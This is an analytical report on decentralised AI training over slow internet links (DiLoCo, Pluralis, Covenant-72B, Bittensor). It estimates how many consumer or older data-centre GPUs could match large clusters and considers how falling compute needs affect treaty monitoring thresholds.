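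For the 671-billion-parameter model, exchanging data only every 500 steps, using 4-bit numbers and sending a quarter of the values would cut communication time from 5,000 years to about four months. This estimate is only arithmetic, and Epoch AI warns that many of these methods are untested at scale or in combination. But the size of the reduction explains why Epoch AI no longer sees bandwidth as the main barrier. For owners of gaming cards, limited memory is harder to work around than bandwidth.

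### Splitting the model across machines

If a model doesn't fit on one card, its developers can divide it among several. The usual method in data centres splits every layer across many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. According to Long, this constant exchange is the main reason large training runs need links of close to 1 TB per second, over 100,000 times the speed of a home connection.

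Pipeline parallelism needs much less communication. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, runs the data through them and sends the results to the machine with the next layers. The machines then pass gradients back in the reverse order. But they have to exchange results and gradients for every piece of text, so they can't wait 500 steps between exchanges as in DiLoCo.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) presented an early demonstration of training over slow connections. Its system set up temporary pipelines at random and rearranged them when a machine failed. It trained a model with 1 billion parameters on T4s, low-end data centre cards, connected at less than 200 Mbit/s. The model used the same parameters in several layers; without this sharing, it would have had about 13 billion. The paper also showed that larger models suit slow connections better. Doubling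 a model's width (the number of values that represent each token) doubles the data that machines pass on but roughly quadruples the calculation, so machines spend a smaller share of their time communicating.

Pluralis, the company that wants to train models on pooled consumer hardware, has since cut the data sent between machines by up to 99%. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) introduced the technique, which underlies what the company calls Protocol Models, in *Subspace Networks*. They report training models with billions of parameters on low-end GPUs connected at 80 Mbit/s, with results that matched those of a data centre with 100 Gbit/s links.

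Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a larger public test of the technique by Pluralis, on a model with 8.6 billion parameters. The model represents each token with 5,120 numbers and processes 4,096 tokens at a time, so without compression each machine would have to pass on

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits.

At 200 Mbit/s, the transfer takes 3.4 seconds, while a typical machine does the calculation in less than 0.3 seconds. Pluralis therefore restricts the model's layers so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct all 5,120 exactly. The transfer then takes about 0.03 seconds.

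The restriction removes more than a quarter of the parameters that an ordinary model of the same shape would have. Pluralis found that its model learned almost as well as a comparison model trained on a single cluster, so spreading the work over the internet did little harm. But the comparison model had the same restriction, so the test doesn't show whether an unrestricted model would have learned more.

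Pluralis's network processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could have performed at peak speed, 63% of the figure for a cluster of H100s training a similar model. So splitting a model over the internet wasted some computing power, but far less than the difference in connection speeds would suggest.

Only some consumer machines qualified for the network. Each contributor needed a card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory, a download speed of at least 200 Mbit/s, and a delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Pluralis calculated that a machine might need to send and receive 113 to 186 Mbit/s at busy times, two to three times the typical home upload speed.

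Above the minimum speed, faster connections did not affect how much work a machine did. Delay seemed to matter more. The machines with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, but part of that gap probably came from the cards, because the machines with short delays more often had L40S data centre cards.

Pluralis also ran the most demanding parts on its own machines. These held the first and last layers, which took about 30% of the network's computing power, and calculated all the averages. The test is good evidence that an organiser with reliable machines can use other people's cards, but much weaker evidence that a network could work without an organiser.

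Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would be easier to train this way, for the same reason as in SWARM. But a larger model also needs a longer chain of machines, and each extra machine adds delay and might fail. Pluralis divided its model into seven parts. Holding one copy of the 671-billion-parameter model would take a chain of at least a couple of hundred RTX 4090s, even with the Adam optimizer's values kept in main memory.

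### How much each added machine contributes

Training many copies of a model separately uses data less efficiently than training one copy. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of different sizes with one, two, four or eight DiLoCo workers and the same total amount of text. With eight workers, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two workers, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than in ordinary training.

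Eliminating even a 1% increase in loss can take a lot of extra computation. From these results, Epoch AI estimates that training with eight workers takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary training to produce an equally good model. If the penalty grows by the same factor with every eightfold increase in workers, training with 10,000 workers would take about six times as much. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation.

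The result depends heavily on which measurement it starts from. Charles and colleagues fitted a curve that relates loss to model size in ordinary training, and the computation in their runs grows with the square of model size. Applying this to their smallest and largest results for eight workers gives a wide range:

| Basis of the estimate | Extra computation with 8 workers | With 10,000 workers |
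|---|---|---|
| Model with 35 million parameters | 2.2× | 35× |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5× | 6× |
| Model with 2.4 billion parameters | 1.25× | 2.7× |

The lower figures are probably a better guide for large models, because the penalty shrank steadily as the models grew. But Charles and colleagues used at most eight workers, and at most four for their models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. Applying the pattern to 10,000 workers means extrapolating 1,250-fold from eight, and it could break down anywhere in that range.

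Adding more machines may improve a model very little. In the 2023 DiLoCo experiments, training a small model with 64 workers instead of eight used eight times as much computation, but its perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. A larger model might have benefited more.

Splitting a model across machines should reduce this penalty, because the penalty depends on the number of separate copies of the model, not the number of cards. If each copy occupies 100 cards, 10,000 cards hold 100 copies. By Epoch AI's rule, the penalty would then be about 2.4 times instead of six. But the rule may not apply to Pluralis's method, which uses a different way of averaging. Pluralis also had to limit the number of copies. It kept the last part of its model at 16 machines, even though that part was the bottleneck for the whole network, because it expected more copies to drift apart and slow down learning.

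Even a sixfold penalty wouldn't make a large pool harmless. The lowest estimate for gaming cards whose owners might take part was 1,400 H100e, assuming that one in a thousand owners of suitable, idle cards joined. That pool would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days if its chips ran at about 24% of their peak speed, as those in Pluralis's network did. With a sixfold penalty, the model would be about as good as one from an ordinary training run of 4 × 10^23 operations.

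That run would break Scher and colleagues' proposed ban, which starts at 10^24 operations, but the model would be no better than one trained in a data centre with less than half that many. Counting FLOP therefore overstates how capable a model an inefficient network can train. The estimate is also generous to the network, because it counts cards with as little as 12 GB of memory, half of what Pluralis required.

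### Old chips, new chips and machines that drop out

In ordinary data parallelism, every machine waits for the slowest one at every step, and a single failure can stop the whole run. A network of privately owned machines would have both problems all the time.

Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes most of the waiting. It divides the chips into separate clusters called learners, which train at their own pace. A central program collects their updates a few layers at a time. It can proceed once a minimum number of learners have sent theirs, but it waits briefly for others if there is spare time. Updates from learners that have processed more text get more weight in the average.

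*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work. A conventional system used 58% if it could carry on with fewer chips, and 27% if it had to stop and restart. The models did about equally well on tests.

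The method also needs little bandwidth by data centre standards. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) puts the requirement for eight data centres at 0.84 Gbit/s, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. The company also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Even 0.84 Gbit/s is 14 times the typical home upload speed.

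To test mixed hardware, the researchers trained a model with 2 billion parameters on four learners with one type of Google TPU and four with another. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and they added another 10% of random variation:

| How the central program collected updates | Useful work | Average score, text | Average score, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
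| Went ahead after one learner | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| Went ahead after one, with a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait recovered nearly all the quality without leaving any chips idle. Douillard concludes that older chips can contribute meaningfully to training.

This is a reasonable conclusion for a company with several generations of chips in its own data centres, but the test covers only a small difference in speed. By comparison, an H100 is about eight times as fast as a V100 and 25 times as fast as an average gaming card. The age gap between the two types of TPU is also uncertain, because the paper's main text lists the v5e and v5p, both from 2023, while its table and Google DeepMind's announcement list the newer v6e instead of the v5e.

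The learners were also clusters with fast internal links. A university's A100s with a good internet connection could serve as a learner, and learners with slower chips could match the speed of the others by using more chips. A single gaming card can't serve as a learner, because it would have to hold the whole model by itself.

Avraham and colleagues tested larger differences in speed with a model of 1 billion parameters. They gave some machines slower connections, so that the fastest processed ten times as much text as the slowest. Training still went about as well as with machines of equal speed, though all the machines had the same type of card. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the machines completed each round of averaging, and recovered once the unreliable ones left.

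Machines came and went throughout Pluralis's public run without causing serious problems, but joining was slow. A new machine usually started with outdated parameters, so it spent 400 steps catching up and another 100 warming up its optimiser before its work counted. At about 50 seconds per step, this took around seven hours. A gaming PC left on overnight would spend most of the night getting ready and have to start again the next evening. PCs that are idle for only a few hours at a time would therefore contribute much less to a network like this than their speed suggests.

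### Why reinforcement learning tolerates slow connections

The methods so far deal with pretraining, in which a model learns from existing text. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. In it, a program scores the model's attempts at tasks such as maths problems, and training makes the better attempts more likely.

Most machines in such a run only have to generate attempts, which they can do without contacting each other. They receive the model's parameters and send back text. A 10,000-token attempt is about 40 kilobytes at four bytes per token, while a full 32-bit gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model is 128 GB.

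The machines do need updated parameters from time to time. For a model of that size, these come to 64 GB at 16-bit precision and would take about 43 minutes to download at 200 Mbit/s. But as Epoch AI explains, the machines can keep generating attempts with a version two to five updates old while the new one downloads.

Generating text also takes up a large share of the chips' time. The model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory, which takes longer than the calculation. Adjusting the parameters involves more operations per token but uses the chip more efficiently. Generation's share grows further if developers discard groups of attempts that all received the same score, because the model learns nothing from them. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those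 that adjusted the parameters.

The machines that adjust the parameters still need fast links or one of the methods that work over slow connections. But in a run like INTELLECT-2, these machines account for only a fifth of the computing power, so an inspector who looked only for well-connected clusters would miss most of the hardware.

More cards can take part by generating text than by training, because generating text takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter instead of 16. An RTX 4090 can run a model about eight times as large as it can train. A model with 32 billion parameters still needs 64 GB at 16-bit precision, so gaming cards can run it only if the owner rounds the parameters to fewer bits or splits the model across several cards.

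## What pooled chips have trained so far and how far behind they are

The largest model trained by pooling chips over the internet is probably Covenant-72B, which came out in March 2026. Training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the largest known runs of late 2025 used. Every participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data centre chips. A later run that relied mostly on gaming and workstation cards used about a fifteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

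### The largest runs used data centre chips

A common rule estimates the size of a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text:

total FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to calculate the gradient. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations (6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion).

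The table compares three models trained over the internet with two that companies trained in ordinary data centres. The test scores come from *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which tested all five models in the same way. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Chips | MMLU |
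|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Data centre servers | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 8 B200s per participant | 67.1% |
| K2 (one data centre) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | Data centre cluster | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B (one data centre) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Data centre cluster | 65.6% |

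Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with approved participants, who together supplied up to 14 servers of eight H100s each. Epoch AI rates the model about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which dates from the same period and took a similar amount of computation to train. So the slow connections between servers don't seem to have wasted much computing power.

Consilience, from the company Nous Research, used nearly five times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that each participant held the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes 640 GB of memory, as much as eight H100s have, so a home computer couldn't have joined. Epoch AI put the largest internet runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but the version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested had used about half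 that.

Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that strangers can train a good model together. More than 70 participants trained it, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Anyone with the hardware could join without approval, and Bittensor, a blockchain network for AI work, paid them. A program called a validator checked their work by applying a sample of the updates to the model and measuring whether its predictions improved. It also compared each participant's results on assigned and unassigned text, which helped expose people who copied someone else's update.

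Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Llama 2 70B on MMLU with just over half the computation. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B also had a final training phase on higher-quality text, more than a quarter of it instructions, which may have raised its test scores. Llama 2 came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B matched a model that was already more than two years old.

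Covenant-72B is weak evidence about unmonitored chips, though, because Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require owners to declare the servers it was trained on. Each participant's server had eight B200s, which by Nvidia's specifications equal about 18 H100s at 16-bit precision, above the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

### What gaming cards have done

The best test of ordinary home hardware is a run that Pluralis opened to volunteers in 2025. It trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world, some with connections as slow as 80 Mbit/s, according to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Pluralis split the model so that no GPU had to hold all of it.

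Keeping so many machines synchronized was difficult. Averaging rounds often failed partway through, and some machines could average their updates with only a tenth of their peers. Pluralis let training continue after failed rounds and accepted that the copies of each part of the model would diverge somewhat. Slow machines that kept joining and leaving also held up the fast ones, because the software gave newcomers work first. Pluralis fixed this by moving newcomers to the back of the queue.

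Pluralis's next public run, Pluralis-8B, is better documented. Over 40 days in May and June 2026, it trained the 8.6-billion-parameter model described earlier on 500 billion tokens, using 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Avraham and colleagues counted 330 contributed machines. They describe these as mostly consumer GPUs, but only 55% had gaming cards, all of them RTX 4090s or 5090s, the fastest of their generations. Another 23% had workstation cards, and 22% had the L40S, a data centre card.

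The share of gaming cards fell during the run. By late June, RTX 4090s and 5090s made up about 40% of the connected machines, and the L40S had become the most common single model. The median machine had 504 GB of main memory, many times what a gaming PC has, and a download speed of 703 Mbit/s. Around two-thirds of the way through, a large group of machines left at the same moment, which Avraham and colleagues suggest could have been one operator's decision or an outage at a hosting company. Many contributors were probably renting servers or running professional equipment, so Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what gaming cards can do in good conditions than of what people's homes can supply.

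The network was also small. Its chips, including Pluralis's own, had a combined peak speed of about 40,000 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, equal to 40 H100s. Outside contributors supplied about 18 of those 40 H100 equivalents, assuming the machines that Pluralis placed in the middle stages had the same cards as its others. The network was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster, so the five dozen outside machines and Pluralis's own together did the work of about 25 H100s in one room.

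INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run, used more than 800 nodes. Most of them only generated attempts at problems, which slow connections hardly affect. But the run started from QwQ-32B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained in the usual way. At 16-bit precision, that model is too large for a single gaming card. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that scattered machines can help improve an existing model, but it provides little evidence about whether they could train one from scratch.

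### Bigger models with much less training

Several projects have claimed larger models than Covenant-72B, but an untrained model can have any number of parameters, so parameter count doesn't measure how much training a project has done.

Macrocosmos, another company on the Bittensor network, trained a model with 100 billion parameters for about two days in mid-2026, stopping after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. By the formula above, that is 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens per second, the network would have needed seven years to process 2 trillion tokens, a typical amount for a model of that size.

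The test is still useful evidence about older data-centre chips, because it ran on 48 A100s. They came from several providers and were in five American data centres connected over the internet. Cruz reports that they trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have with fast links between them. That figure excludes pauses to combine the copies of the model, which took up about 18% of the time. The median upload speed was 856 Mbit/s, 14 times that of a typical home.

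0G Labs (2026) claims the record with a 107-billion-parameter model that it trained in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections, using a method it developed with China Mobile. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights and test results. Until then, the parameter count alone isn't enough to compare the run with Covenant-72B in computation or quality.

Covenant-72B's developers left Bittensor after a dispute over how the network was run. BlockEden.xyz reports that a trillion-parameter training run was announced in April 2026 for the part of the network they had used. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the much smaller model that followed, which had 8.6 billion parameters and came out of a 70-day contest. Participants each took the best version so far and tried to improve it on their own hardware. If a test showed a reliable improvement,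 the new version replaced the old one, which happened 203 times.

Teutonic-I has an eighth as many parameters as Covenant-72B but scored 75.3% on MMLU, eight points higher. Its training shows that many owners can improve one model by taking turns, with their chips connected only to pass on a finished version. Because every participant trained alone, it doesn't show that scattered chips can work together on one run. The developers haven't identified the training data or said whether anyone checked it for test questions, so the scores may overstate the model's ability.

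In *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis*, greyAll published the starting version of a successor with 110 billion parameters. This version consisted of random numbers and had not yet been trained.

### The gap to the largest developers

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in decentralised training runs has grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for the largest runs overall. In December 2025, decentralised runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest runs.

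Growth seems to have stalled since then. At 20-fold a year, the largest decentralised run would have reached about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by December 2026, nine times the size of Covenant-72B. None of the later runs above came close. If the largest runs of any kind kept growing 5-fold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2025, they are now about 5,000 times the size of Covenant-72B. Even if decentralised training returned to its old growth rate now, it would catch up in early 2033, rather than in mid-2031 as it would have without the stall. However, the trend is based on a handful of projects, so one well-funded run could bring decentralised training back to it.

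The fastest active network Epoch AI found was Templar, which was then training Covenant-72B at an effective 9 × 10^17 operations per second. A leading data centre could manage about 3 × 10^20, roughly 300 times as many.

That ratio probably overstates the network's computing power. At 9 × 10^17 operations per second, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days, but Templar started the run on 12 September 2025 and the finished model came out on 10 March 2026. Averaged over those six months, the computation comes to about 3 × 10^16 operations per second, 30 times less than Epoch AI's figure and 10,000 times less than the data centre's. The average rate while training was running was somewhat higher if training finished before the release or paused along the way.

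A shortage of participants explains at least part of the shortfall. Lidin and colleagues had to stretch the training schedule because fewer people took part than they had planned for. Slow connections don't explain the shortfall, because Rahman notes that the run spent 94.5% of its time calculating. This supports Sevilla's view that decentralised projects will run short of chips before bandwidth.

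According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, and the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's site in Memphis had about 1.1 million H100e by August 2026. At 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, that site would be over 700 times as fast as Templar, based on Epoch AI's figure for Templar.

### How many owners might join

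Some of the unmonitored chips would be enough for a large training run if their owners were willing to take part. Epoch AI judges how many owners might join by looking at two earlier networks: Folding@home, which relied on goodwill, and Bitcoin, which pays its participants.

Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, mainly for medical research. It peaked in spring 2020, when many people wanted to help with Covid-19 research. At 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, it was faster than the world's top 500 supercomputers combined. Sevilla's figure of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days is based on that speed.

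Matching that speed today would take about 60,000 average gaming cards running at peak speed, or 250,000 running at the 24% of peak that Pluralis-8B reached. Pluralis's volunteer run attracted about 1,700 cards.

Folding@home is a poor model for AI training in several ways:

- Its computers never had to wait for one another. Each worked on a small job, sent back the result and could leave whenever its owner liked. A machine that joined Pluralis-8B needed about seven hours before its work counted.
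- It had no penalty for adding machines. If training on many separate copies of a model costs a factor of six, 2 × 10^25 operations would produce a model only as good as an ordinary run of about 3.5 × 10^24.
- People joined during a global emergency, for a cause that almost everyone supported. A private company's chatbot may not have the same appeal.

The comparison may understate what pooled gaming cards could do. These cards have become several times faster at 16-bit arithmetic since 2020, so the same number of owners could now contribute more computing power.

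Requests to join Pluralis-8B are a more direct measure of demand. They came from 612 internet addresses, and Pluralis admitted 208 of these, with room for only about 60 at a time. If all 612 had joined at once, each with one machine of the average contributor's speed, they would have supplied about 180 H100e. That is enough to matter to a regulator worried about runs of 10^24 FLOP, but it is less than a thousandth of a leading data centre. Pluralis's strict hardware requirements probably put off many others.

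Bitcoin suggests a much higher limit. Epoch AI estimates that its miners own about $30 billion of equipment, enough money to build an AI data centre of about one gigawatt and train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI concludes from the two networks that decentralised training could become 30 to 3,000 times as fast.

Bitcoin's mining machines would be of little use for AI because they can do only one kind of calculation. Epoch AI's estimate starts from one mining company's costs of $30 million for each quintillion (10^18) calculations per second. About $19 million of that is for mining machines and $11 million is for buildings and electrical equipment. Miners could therefore reuse perhaps $11 billion of the $30 billion for AI and would have to replace the rest.

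They have plenty of electricity, though. At the efficiency Epoch AI's source assumes, the whole network would draw about 14 gigawatts, many times what $30 billion of AI chips would need.

Bitcoin is also weak evidence about networks with scattered owners. The estimate uses the costs of a company that builds large sites with their own power supply. If payments concentrated AI chips in the same way, much of the network would be in large buildings that an authority could find. Bitcoin also pays for any correct calculation, whereas an AI network needs a way to check whether each contribution improved the model and someone willing to pay for the result.

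### Matching a 300,000-H100e data centre

The gap looks different in numbers of cards. Suppose someone wanted to match the largest data centre of June 2025, with 300,000 H100e, using RTX 5070s, the most common gaming card on Steam in November 2026. At 61.7 TFLOP/s each, they would need

300,000 × 990 ÷ 61.7 ≈ 4.8 million cards.

With A100s, at 312 TFLOP/s, the answer is about 950,000.

Scattering the chips raises these numbers in two ways. First, slow connections leave the chips idle part of the time. Pluralis-8B reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster, and Macrocosmos's A100s reached 65% of the speed they reach with fast links. Second, training many copies of the model wastes some of the work. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would occupy about 450 cards with 12 GB each, so 4.8 million cards would hold about 10,700 copies. Epoch AI's rule gives a roughly sixfold penalty for that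 many copies, and nearly as large a penalty for the A100s.

| | On paper | After slow connections | After the penalty for many copies too |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070s | 4.8 million | 7.6 million | 46 million |
| Electricity | 1.7 GW | 2.7 GW | 16 GW |
| A100s | 950,000 | 1.5 million | 8.8 million |
| Electricity | 0.8 GW | 1.2 GW | 7 GW |

The electricity figures assume 350 watts for a gaming PC (250 for the card and 100 for everything else) and 6.5 kilowatts for a server with eight A100s. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a data centre with 300,000 H100e would need only about 0.26 GW for its computers. Epoch AI puts New York City's peak demand at 11 GW.

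There are too few A100s to reach the number in the final column, since Nvidia sold only about 1.7 million. Even the number on paper would take roughly every A100 that still works. There are enough gaming cards. Forty-six million RTX 5070s have the computing power of 2.9 million H100s, which is about a quarter of the middle estimate for all consumer GPUs. However, it is half of what all cards with at least 12 GB of memory could supply, and twice what those cards could supply if only a quarter were idle at any time.

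These estimates extrapolate far beyond the evidence. Nobody has trained a model in a chain of 450 cards, while Pluralis used seven stages and Macrocosmos sixteen. Adding cards to make up for the penalty would also create more copies, which would raise the penalty again. An A100 can't use the 8-bit number format in which newer chips often train, so matching a site that uses it could take twice as many A100s. But the measurements for larger models suggest a penalty closer to three than six, which would halve the numbers in the last column.

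### Volunteers, companies and governments

How much of this loss applies depends on who collects the chips.

**Volunteers** face all of these problems because they use home internet connections, switch their computers off and can't be made to stay. Their training runs so far have been small, and matching Folding@home's peak would take tens or hundreds of times as many cards as Pluralis has attracted.

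A company could avoid both losses by buying used A100s and putting them in one building with fast links. Matching 300,000 H100e would still be impractical, because hardly any owners would sell. The building's computers would also draw about 0.8 GW, close to the capacity of the third-largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and cooling and other equipment would add 20 to 50%.

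A smaller purchase, such as 10,000 A100s, is more plausible. Those chips would provide about 3,150 H100e, more than Folding@home had at its peak. At half their peak 16-bit speed, they could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, 25 times as many as training Covenant-72B took. They would draw about 8 megawatts, and Scher and colleagues think authorities could probably find a cluster of that size.

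A company can also use old chips it already owns. Google DeepMind (2026) presents its method for mixing chip generations as a way to use spare capacity wherever it is. Such reuse matters less for monitoring, because an authority that watches Google's data centres would already cover those chips.

Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could carry out training runs above current legal thresholds on scattered data centre chips, at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the run. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to runs much larger than anyone has tried over the internet, so the cost estimates are less certain than the general trend.

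A government could order owners to hand over their chips, so it wouldn't have to rely on their goodwill or buy chips second-hand. It would probably start with cloud companies, which hold most of the older data centre chips, far more than universities do.

A government that can't buy the newest chips might accept the higher electricity use of old ones. A100s need about 2.6 kilowatts per H100e, three times as much as the chips at Colossus 2. But Huawei already runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia that needs a similar amount. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e.

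Seizing gaming cards would be a much larger undertaking. A government could move them into its own buildings, as Chinese workshops have done with RTX 4090s, to avoid relying on home internet connections. The cards would still have little memory and lack the fast links of A100 servers. Officials would have to visit shops, cafés and millions of homes to collect 4.8 million cards, and they could hardly keep that secret.

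## How much computing power would be dangerous, and how that changes

Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. The thresholds in laws and treaty drafts are informed guesses, and the number needed probably falls every year as training methods improve. If it falls by a factor of three each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to shrink to one ordinary gaming card within about five years. Modifying or running a model that has already been released often takes only one card today.

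### What a threshold stands in for

"Dangerous" has several meanings in this debate. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A model that helps a novice make a biological weapon would also be dangerous, and might take far less compute to train. The EU's threshold is a proxy for capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, not for a particular harm.

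Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they based their compute thresholds on existing models. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless. DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They set their ban a little below that to leave a buffer in case better algorithms make it possible to train equally capable models with less computing power.

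*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the case for using training compute as a proxy for risk. More compute usually means a lower loss, which usually means more capability, which usually means more risk. Unlike risk itself, compute is easy to calculate, even before training starts, and cloud companies can check the figure. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) likewise says that laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify in advance.

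The main criticism is that the correlations are too loose. Heim and Koessler respond to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Recent evidence favours Hooker on both points. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A 10^26 FLOP threshold would therefore miss most of that year's models from a leading developer, though possibly not the strongest.

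Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure but argue that it only has to work as a first filter. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator, which would then review tests of what the model can do. The developer of a large but harmless model would have some extra paperwork, and the regulator could adjust the threshold as evidence comes in.

That is a good defence of thresholds for known companies. It doesn't help much with unmonitored chips, because a developer who trains in secret never submits a model for testing. Setting the right limit on undeclared clusters therefore matters much more, since no later testing can make up for a badly chosen one.

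### The falling-threshold argument

Scher and colleagues argue that chip monitoring can last only a few years, because better training methods keep shrinking the smallest cluster an authority has to watch, until it would have to watch ordinary computers too. They also assume, without saying so, that methods improve as fast for small training runs as for large ones, and that the capability level that counts as dangerous stays the same. If either assumption is wrong, the cluster limit need not fall as fast as headline estimates of algorithmic progress suggest.

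The arithmetic is simple. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents,

limit after t years = 16 ÷ (yearly factor)^t.

The table starts at the end of 2026, when it assumes a dangerous run takes 10^24 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would need two years for such a run, and the limit then shrinks so that a dangerous run always takes two years. The middle column uses the factor of 3 that Scher and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues' research on language models. The slower rate of 1.8 is the low end of the range in that research, and the faster rate of 10 is Epoch AI's best guess.

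| End of year | Limit if compute needs fall 1.8× a year (H100e) | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2027 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| 2028 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
| 2029 | 2.7 | 0.59 | 0.016 |
| 2030 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.0016 |
| 2031 | 0.85 | 0.066 | 0.00016 |
| Time until the limit equals one RTX 5070 | 9.4 years | 5 years | 2.4 years |
| The same, if a dangerous run takes 10^26 FLOP in 2026 | 17 years | 9 years | 4.4 years |

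The limit reaches the RTX 5070's 0.062 H100e at the end of 2031 if the factor is 3, and in the first half of 2029 if it is 10.

The amount of compute a dangerous run would take today matters about as much as how fast that amount falls. If it is 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^24, the middle date moves from 2031 to about 2036. Nobody can measure the amount, because nobody has trained a superintelligence. Researchers can observe how fast compute needs fall only for things that models can already do.

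The table also leaves out memory limits, so its dates are probably too early for gaming cards. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a run that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP in five years. Developers often use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a run of that size would train a model with about 5.9 billion parameters. Training it in the standard way takes about 94 GB of memory, and an RTX 5070 has 12 GB. The card's owner would have to split the model across several cards or train a much smaller model on more text, which is less efficient.

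### Whether compute needs still fall threefold a year

The factor of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from standard test collections. They then fitted the formula

loss = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β.

The effective parameter and token counts are the real counts multiplied by factors that grow exponentially with the year of publication. If a 2022 model uses fewer parameters and tokens than a 2019 model but predicts text equally well, the formula treats the difference as the result of better methods. In the best-fitting version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year (1.8 to 6.3).

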